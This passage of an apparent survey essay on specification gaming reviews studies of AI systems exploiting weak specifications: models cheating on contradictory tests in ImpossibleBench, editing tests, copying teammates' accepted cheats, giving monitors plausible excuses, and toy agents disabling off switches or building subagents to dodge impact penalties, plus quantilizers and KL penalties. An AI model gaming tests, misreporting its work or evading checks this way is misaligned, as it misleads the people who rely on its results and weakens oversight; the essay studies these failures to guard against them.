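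A newer model did no better when its instructions did not ask for a postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 simple Python tasks, ten times each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so their specifications allowed any output. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification. The example in the prompt explains much of this, since its program had no postcondition and was followed by a few tests whose results Dafny assumes during verification.

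Most of these programs were correct, since 92.6% of all the attempts passed the ordinary tests. Dafny had proved that they would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right answers. The "99.1% verified" figure therefore does not measure how many programs gave correct answers.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every postcondition to use a definition from the specification. This rule does not guarantee that the definition is a good one. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list. If the definition of a correct maximum accepts any non-negative number, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

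They ran this system on two collections of Rust tasks. In the first, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and in the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation for many of these failures, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could account for some. A correct program can also have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 programs in the second collection that passed the hidden tests, only 41% passed a stricter evaluation, which included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs.

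None of these studies shows that a model weakened a specification to make its proof easier. To test that, researchers could ask the same model for specifications of the same tasks, telling it in only half of the trials that it would have to prove them.

### Training against a fixed specification

In other experiments, researchers fix the objective and observe how an AI system meets it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models to score well with one automatic judge, the proxy, and used a second judge to represent the true objective. As the models moved further from their original behaviour, the second judge's score rose to a peak and then fell. Larger models over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones.

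*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also takes into account how much data the proxy was trained on. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons and K measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, the best achievable performance grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more improvement. Doubling the useful distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons.

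A verifier does not make the errors of taste that a learned proxy can, but it can reward a system only for meeting the specification it has. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, for which an AI system must write both a program and a proof. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that AI had translated from one language to another and found that "a handful" had trivial solutions. Some had lost a requirement in translation, and others came from specifications that people had left incomplete. The paper gives no count, so the share of such tasks in the benchmark is unknown.

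Max Tan, one of the benchmark's creators, later trained a small model on such tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Tan rewarded the model for writing Dafny programs that passed verification, with partial credit for programs that compiled. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. This looked like rapid progress, so Tan read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks whose answers had been logged.

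The answers had become short and repetitive. One task, called Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function for calculating the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program just called that function. Tan describes both as "specification hacking", but returning 0 does not solve the packing problem, whereas the farm program gives the right answer for every input. The farm program therefore meets the definition of a correct program and defeats only Tan's aim of teaching the model to write algorithms.

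Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate all 2,334 usable Dafny tasks in the benchmark, and kept the 1,149 that did not seem too easy and whose specifications seemed faithful without giving away too much of the answer. In training on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. Because the filter also removed easy tasks, the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much of the earlier gain came from weak specifications. The five answers are too few to measure this either, but they do show that a model found loopholes that nobody had planted.

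### Tests that contradict the task

To count how often a system games its objective, researchers need a way to recognise when it does. Many ask another language model to read the system's reasoning afterwards, a method that *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes as underdeveloped. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by altering the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might demand 3. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy. They told the AI systems to follow the description, so a program that passed all the tests had almost certainly broken the instructions, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating.

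The experiments used 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real open-source software. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. The SWE-bench systems had more tools and had to work with many files.

On the contest problems with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests. Its rate fell to 1% under the strictest instructions, which were to stop and explain if any test was inconsistent with the description, and not to write code merely to pass the tests. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from more than 85% to 33%.

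Strict wording had much less effect on SWE-bench. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 66% of tasks under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.1 were 55% and 50%. In the main experiment, the systems received feedback on failed tests and had to keep working, even if they had noticed the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues then let them end the task by asking for a person to intervene, which reduced cheating more than strict wording did.

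| Model | Strict instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | A much smaller fall than for the other two |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the systems then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved more of their performance but prevented only some kinds of cheating.

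A cheating rate like this combines acts with different consequences. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided that an altered test's expected result was wrong and corrected it. The model broke an explicit rule against changing tests, but it did not have to make the software misbehave. If a model instead leaves the altered test alone and writes a program that passes it, the software contradicts its description. When they cheated on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

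### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents often work in teams and read one another's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used contest problems from ImpossibleBench to study what happens when one member of a team cheats. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, each a single session with a model, which in most cases was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid wrote down the design, analysis and predictions before each experiment.

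Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could open a record showing the code their teammates submitted in the previous round and whether each submission was accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The instructions for teams said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, this sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence. The cheats arose naturally, so they probably appeared more often on problems where agents were inclined to cheat anyway, which weakens the comparison between 94% and 4%.

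Vaid's later experiments avoid this second weakness by planting cheats in the record and varying their number. The effect is still large, although the starting rate for GPT-5.6 Luna is much higher than 7%.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

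Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it if they could still see it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. One explanation is that agents can learn from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating is accepted. Every honest program in the record has failed the faulty test, and the cheat is an example of code that passes.

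Warnings worked better, especially early ones. If an honest agent had posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the record for the second problem was empty, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not outlast the conversation.

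Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on one of the two problems the networks worked on, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a cheat spreads must depend heavily on the task.

### Misreading the intention, or disregarding it

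A system might game an objective because it misunderstands what people want, or it might understand and game the objective anyway. Experimenters can partly distinguish these explanations by making the intention clearer. If misunderstanding is the cause, the gaming should then largely stop.

The fall in GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the contest problems fits this explanation. Under the loosest instructions, it was supposed to follow the description and pass every test. It couldn't do both, so it had to guess which mattered more. The explanation fits its behaviour on SWE-bench less well, because it still cheated on 54% of tasks under strict instructions. When it could ask a person to step in, the rate fell to 9%, which suggests that it could often tell something was wrong with the task.

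In a more direct experiment, Vaid used a note in the record to tell agents that the visible test was known to be faulty. The note roughly halved the share of agents that copied an accepted cheat in two models: GPT-4.1 went from 86% to 44%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 61% to 32%. For GPT-5.6 Luna the share fell only from 95% to 81%. The agents that still cheated had read both the note and a rule against the cheat, so ignorance of either cannot explain their cheating.

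The agents may still have believed that the rule no longer applied, just as people treat a rule as relaxed when they see others break it with approval. One agent wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, so Vaid relies more on the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat.

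Some cases are ambiguous even to a careful reader. In one SWE-bench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make the web framework Django use new names for two database settings instead of the old ones, but the altered test required the old name to take priority when both were present. The model wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, a common and respectable reason in software. A second model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Overall, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

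The specification-writing studies point to a different kind of failure. GPT-5.3 Codex could solve most of the problems that it specified wrongly, and it gained nothing from a faulty specification. Its errors probably came from failing to express all of a problem's requirements in logic, rather than from misunderstanding them. People produce most misformalisations in the same way.

### Whether stronger models game more

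Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In Vaid's results, cheating did not consistently increase with capability either. GPT-5.6 Luna copied accepted cheats more often than the much older GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.6 Terra copied them less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied them.

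Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so the results don't show that one company has solved the problem. Vaid also reports that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the reverse order in a different setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5.

Stronger models are better at finding and carrying out loopholes, so a weak model's low rate of cheating may show only that it could not manage the cheat. But stronger models can also be better at noticing that a test is wrong and saying so, if their training has encouraged that. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every trial, so its honesty did not come from an inability to see the problem. The experiments compare finished models that differ in size, training data and much else, so they cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training.

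### How far the tasks resemble real work

In ImpossibleBench a system can pass only by cheating, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution. The 76% for GPT-5 is therefore how often it cheats when it cannot pass honestly, and the rate in ordinary programming could be far lower. Zhong and colleagues also found that the easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. They suggest that even taking a shortcut may require a good understanding of the software.

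The researchers also found some evidence of cheating on tasks with honest solutions. They ran their monitors on successful attempts at the original benchmarks, where the tests were unaltered but the systems could see and edit them. The monitors flagged some of these attempts, and most of the flagged attempts that the researchers read did involve cheating. They do not estimate how often models cheat in real work, but impossible tests are evidently not the only cause of cheating.

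Vaid's experiments are artificial in other ways. Most began with a planted cheat, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the agents had no continuing responsibility for the software. Real teams of agents do share code and records of accepted work, and real automatic tests do contain mistakes, but the experiments don't show how often these conditions occur together.

Tan's training run is closer to ordinary practice, because the weak specifications were already in a benchmark that its creators had checked. But nobody controlled where the loopholes were, so Tan could recognise them only by reading the answers.

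## Changing the definition after each failure

After reading the model's answers, Tan discarded the tasks with suspect specifications and trained again. Most people who catch a system gaming a definition do something similar and change the definition. As a procedure, redefinition has four steps:

1. Propose a formal definition.
2. Search for a case that it wrongly accepts.
3. Amend the definition to exclude that case.
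4. Return to step 2, and stop when the search finds nothing.

The definition of sorting needed one round, which added the rearrangement clause.

### A loop that ends

Researchers in formal methods, who prove programs correct, use a similar loop to write programs automatically. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one piece of software proposes a program and a verifier looks for an input on which that program fails. For example, the task might be to return the larger of two whole numbers between 0 and 15. The specification requires the result to equal one of the inputs and be at least as large as both.

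- The loop starts with one example, (3, 1). "Return the first number" gets it right, but the verifier finds that this program fails on (1, 3).
- The next program has to be right on both examples. "Always return 3" is, but the verifier finds that it fails on (5, 2).
- The next program compares the two numbers and returns the larger. The verifier checks all 256 pairs, finds no failure, and the loop ends.

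Each counterexample permanently removes at least one candidate, so the loop must end if there are finitely many candidates. Its ending is also meaningful because the verifier can check every input against the specification, with an immediate result for each, so nobody can later supply an input that it missed.

But this loop amends the program and leaves the specification alone. When people amend the specification itself, they can lose all three advantages.

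People writing a definition may not know what cases are possible. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports interviews with users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly altering them. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it, which few people would think to rule out in advance.

The judge is also slower and less certain, because they can no longer use the specification to decide whether a case is acceptable. Contributors to Formal Conjectures could make most of their repairs by comparing the Lean code with an accurate English original. No such original exists for "low impact", and people may disagree about a case, as mathematicians did about the hollow cube.

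Finally, whoever games the definition later may be better at finding exploits than the people who tested it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model MiMo kept repairing its training tasks until their attacking agent could find no more exploits, but a stronger agent might still find some.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a weaker searcher can achieve. GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired the automatic checkers for 102 command-line tasks, for up to 15 rounds. Then the stronger Claude Opus 5, which could read the repaired checkers' code, attacked them.

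| Rounds of repair | Opus 5's attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% |
| 10 | 67.0% |
| 15 | 63.1% |

The first two rounds helped more than the other thirteen combined. Opus 5 did much worse without access to the code or hints, and its success rate under those conditions fell from 30.1% to 12.1% over the 15 rounds. So the repairs were worthwhile, but a stronger attacker that knew the definition still usually beat it.

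Patches can also exclude good cases. Zeng and colleagues accepted a patch only if a reviewing model approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a model that had not seen those solutions could still solve the task. Dropping these requirements lowered the success rate of Opus 5's attacks to 57.5%, but it also lowered the pass rate of its honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. One patch allowed all 11 known solutions but blocked a new honest one.

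### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that a patch tends to move a search to a close variant of whatever the patch excluded. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to make a slow set of software tests finish sooner, and the formal objective is running time. The system knows five ways to reduce it:

| Rank | Change | Running time |
|---|---|---|
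| 1 | Delete the slow tests | 2 seconds |
| 2 | Mark the slow tests as skipped | 3 seconds |
| 3 | Run the slow tests on empty inputs | 5 seconds |
| 4 | Report last week's results again | 6 seconds |
| 5 | Make the software faster | 60 seconds |

An engineer wants a system to make some software faster, but the system deletes the slow tests instead. The engineer adds "Don't delete tests" to the definition of the objective, and the system skips them. The engineer then adds "Every test has to run", and the system runs them on empty inputs. After both changes, the software is no faster than it was.

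The top four solutions all score well because they avoid the slow work. Patching the definition to rule out one way of avoiding it leaves the others available. The engineer could exclude all four by requiring every test to make the same checks on the same inputs each time, but only after noticing what the four have in common. A more capable system might also know other tricks that would rank above the fifth row.

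Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to advertising it. After one more patch it goes back to chores, and the programmers think they have succeeded. Later it works out how to make brains produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal. Good behaviour after a patch may only mean that the system has not yet found another unwanted way to meet its goal.

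He expects this pattern under three conditions: the system searches for anything that achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the close variants, and nobody can state exactly what is valuable. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who forbids a program to play in the centre can check that playing in no other square has almost the same effect. Chess is far richer, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to keep adding patches about which positions are good.

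Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the argument in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models to score well in simulated versions of real regulations, such as the rules for airline tickets, and added a written rule to close each loophole the models found. They continued for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, later strategies worked the same way as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the new rules.

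The best scores mostly came early, though, and many later loopholes scored poorly, so the patches may have lowered the scores from exploitation without ending it. A careful legislator might write better patches. A language model wrote these, and Liu and colleagues say many addressed how a loophole looked rather than how it worked.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that he basically agreed but doubted that sensible people would build an AI to maximise something and then add ad hoc penalties. If people can't define what they want, he argued, they need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives Christiano had in mind would also search for a maximum once somebody worked out the details.

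Another response is to treat patches as examples of the intended rule. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. He suggests that the robot should learn what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases. One commenter pointed out that this works only when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the examples. Armstrong agreed, and said he no longer really held the view in his post.

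### Penalties for side effects

Many patches are necessary because an objective specifies what should change but not what should stay the same. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, studied a task in which an agent requests money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The checker accepted a run in which the agent sent the same request twice. Abrich added a rule about the number of new requests, and a similar one for a task that queues songs. The new rules rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. But another run of the song task, in which the agent also started playing music without being asked, passed both before and after the repair.

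Nobody can write a separate rule for everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have tried to define "side effect" or "low impact" in general and subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat writing a reward function as a repeated game in which designers correct the function after each mistake. Correction is useless if the mistake was irreversible, as when a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, so they want an agent that keeps later corrections worthwhile.

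The definition of the penalty then went through the same loop. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a reward of this form:

task reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it, which irreversibly changes the world. With two of the three measures of difference tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent the change.

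They then compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another world, the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will break if it reaches the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a difference. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

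A further change is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised just once for rescuing the vase, so breaking it afterwards gains nothing. This baseline misses delayed effects, because the vase is not yet broken when the agent puts it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would happen after the action and after inaction if the agent did nothing more.

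The measure of difference needed repair too. Earlier methods measured only how hard it would be to return to the baseline. An agent can't return after breaking one vase or after breaking a hundred, so both cost the same. Relative reachability instead takes every possible state x and averages the loss of access to it:

average over x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. With two vases, each intact or broken, there are four states. An agent that has broken neither can reach all four. Breaking one leaves two within reach, so the penalty is 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, so the penalty is 3/4.

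Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

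where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could get 10 on one goal and 5 on another, and that after breaking a vase it could get 4 and 5. The top of the fraction is 6 and the bottom is 15, so the agent loses 0.4λ.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could gain ability by hiding, and its designers could not then correct it. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with the baseline in which the agent never acts. With either measure, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch, while agents penalised for all changes did not. They add that penalising gains can discourage useful changes.

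The idea worked surprisingly well in simple worlds, where Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The agent avoided many side effects there too.

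"Doing nothing" still needs a definition. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so the penalty does not count any damage that the crash would also have caused, such as spilled coffee. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses its baseline to measure impact, not to judge how good a result is. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting λ after each observed success or failure.

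### Building a second agent

Armstrong describes a different kind of problem in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful. A robot in a long corridor gets a reward when any robot is on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents having great power. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting, so the value of that goal depends on how many moves the robot is from a teleporter.

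At first the penalty works. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, and any step nearer or further away changes its ability to reach the red button. If λ is large, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from a teleporter.

Now suppose the robot can build another robot from materials nearby. Building doesn't change the first robot's distance from a teleporter, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing for ever, which by definition also incurs no penalty. The second robot goes straight to a teleporter and then to the blue button. This plan earns more reward if walking would take at least three turns longer than building, and it creates a robot with exactly the power that the penalty was meant to prevent.

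The second robot might change what the first could achieve, for example by being able to carry it to the red button. Armstrong answers that the second robot can commit to keeping the first one's measured ability constant. It might promise to take the first robot to the red button in two turns if asked, and the first robot never asks.

Turner welcomed the argument and called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He thought it plausible that an agent's own power has a clean formal definition, in which case the fault lies in the design of the measure, not in the difficulty of specifying human values. Another commenter doubted that the second robot would be so free, because building something that will later weaken the first robot should incur a large penalty unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong replied that, on further analysis, the second robot might need no constraint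 after its first action.

The example is artificial and requires a robot that can build a capable successor with little effort, but it exposes a larger gap than the sushi example did. The formula measures what one agent could do, while "low impact" describes what happens to the world. Changing the baseline cannot fix this. The designers would have to define what else counts as an extension of the agent, or measure impact in some other way.

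### What failed definitions teach

A failed definition can still be useful to the person who proposed it. Before the experiments with sushi and vases, few people could have said that "side effect" involves a comparison with what would have happened anyway, or that the comparison has to restart at each step. Lakatos valued counterexamples to Euler's formula for a similar reason.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes this kind of work as a cooperative game. The Builder proposes a plan and states its assumptions, and the Breaker looks for a case where the plan fails. Both want to find out which proposals could work, so the best counterexamples rule out many similar proposals at once. By this standard, Armstrong's second robot is a better counterexample than the sushi, because it could defeat every penalty that measures only one agent's abilities.

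One commenter objected that the game can lead researchers away from good ideas, because they may treat each speculative danger as decisive, abandon a simple proposal that might have worked in experiments, and end up with a convoluted one. The post's author replied that the Builder can always argue that a counterexample is improbable, and that researchers should return to abandoned proposals when they get stuck. This advice is reasonable, but it may be hard to follow for a researcher who has just seen a proposal fail.

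Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, warns that people with mathematical training feel they are doing real work only once they have equations, so they hurry to write down a formula. They can then go on proving things about it without checking whether it fits the concept they began with. Shimi says he made this mistake when he tried to define "goal-directedness", and that Wentworth's criticism of ad hoc definitions grew out of a discussion of that attempt. He also thinks that people from fields where formal models are rare, such as philosophy, may need the opposite advice.

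Shimi admits that he has no complete cure. He advises researchers not to get attached to any formula, to look for cases where it fails, and to keep returning to the intuitions and applications that made the concept worth defining. Wentworth recommends working through at least three uses of a concept, as different as possible, and then trying to unify them. For low impact, a model built for one use might measure changes in the agent's own abilities, and a model built for another, changes in what the people around it can do. If a robot that can teleport anywhere were built in a corridor with people in it, the first model might show no change and the second a large one. A researcher with both models would have a reason to examine that case before relying on either.

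## Reproducing intended behaviour under restrictions

A designer can keep an imperfect definition, instead of repairing it after each failure, by starting from behaviour that people already accept and limiting how far optimisation can move away from it. Such methods come from separate lines of research and have no common name, but "replication under constraints" describes them well because they copy trusted behaviour and use the formal objective only to adjust it.

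### Choosing among the best of what people already do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful engineer, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the formal objective, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions the source might take.

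The engineer in the earlier example wants slow software tests to finish sooner. If one of a million changes that trusted engineers might make deletes the tests, and this gives the shortest running time, a maximiser will choose that change. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the fastest 10,000 changes, so its risk of deleting the tests is one in 10,000.

To derive the general bound, let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes a, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm a does.

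1. Keeping only the best fraction q and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. The designer doesn't need a formula for harm, because the argument works for every function c.

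Taylor also proved that no other method scores higher while keeping this guarantee. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, all the harm might lie in that action, and the bound would fail. A method therefore does best by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a similar method is easy to implement. A program can draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so no action is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

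### What the quantilizer assumes and gives up

The bound is useful only if the base rarely takes harmful actions. If one base action in 50 is harmful, a limit of 100 times that rate allows every action to be harmful.

The assumption that c is never negative also matters. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides true performance into the stated reward and a hidden remainder. Suppose one demonstration in 100 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another one in 100 has a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, so the demonstrations look safe, but the harmful ones may be the top 1% by stated reward. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the harms have a known limit and the benefits do not, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

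The limit also applies to good actions. A brilliant solution that engineers would find once in a million attempts turns up at most once in 10,000. Lowering q to find it more often also weakens the bound on harm. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) therefore recommends the method only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

Quantilizers are also harder to apply to long tasks. Suppose harm occurs only after two unusual choices in a row, and that under the base distribution each has a probability of 1 in 100 and both together 1 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer applied separately to each choice might make both every time. Applied once to the whole plan, it makes both at most one time in 100, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

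Carey tested the method in three video games, using recordings of people playing. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to travel forwards, but its stated reward was for leaning forwards, and a program that maximised this reward made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory's guarantee for quantilizers applied. Carey's programs learned the base behaviour from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

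### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models often use a softer restriction. They train a model to earn a high reward, usually one learned from people's judgements, and subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier reference model:

average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives response x, π₀(x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and infinite if the trained model gives a response that the reference model never gives.

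KL penalises a model very lightly for occasionally giving a response with an extreme reward. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless response once in 100 million times, and a faulty reward function scores it 1 million. Raising its frequency to one in 10,000 adds 100 to the average reward, but the KL is only about 0.0008. The quality of the other 9,999 responses in every 10,000 doesn't change.

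Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can go on without limit if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the chance p of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a model gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t. Those rewards add at least about c to the average, and the KL is about (c/t) × ln(1/p). Because ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises. A model can therefore reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a model may be no more useful than the reference model.

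With light tails, a small KL allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for unusually high-scoring text. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

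This is reassuring about those two models, which were small even in 2024, but light tails are not enough if the errors depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true performance fell under optimisation. They also note that their theorem shows only that bad low-KL models exist, and that training may not find one. Capping the reward would rule out such models, but a cap can introduce a new error. A share-trading program with capped rewards, for example, would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

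### A stricter measure of distance

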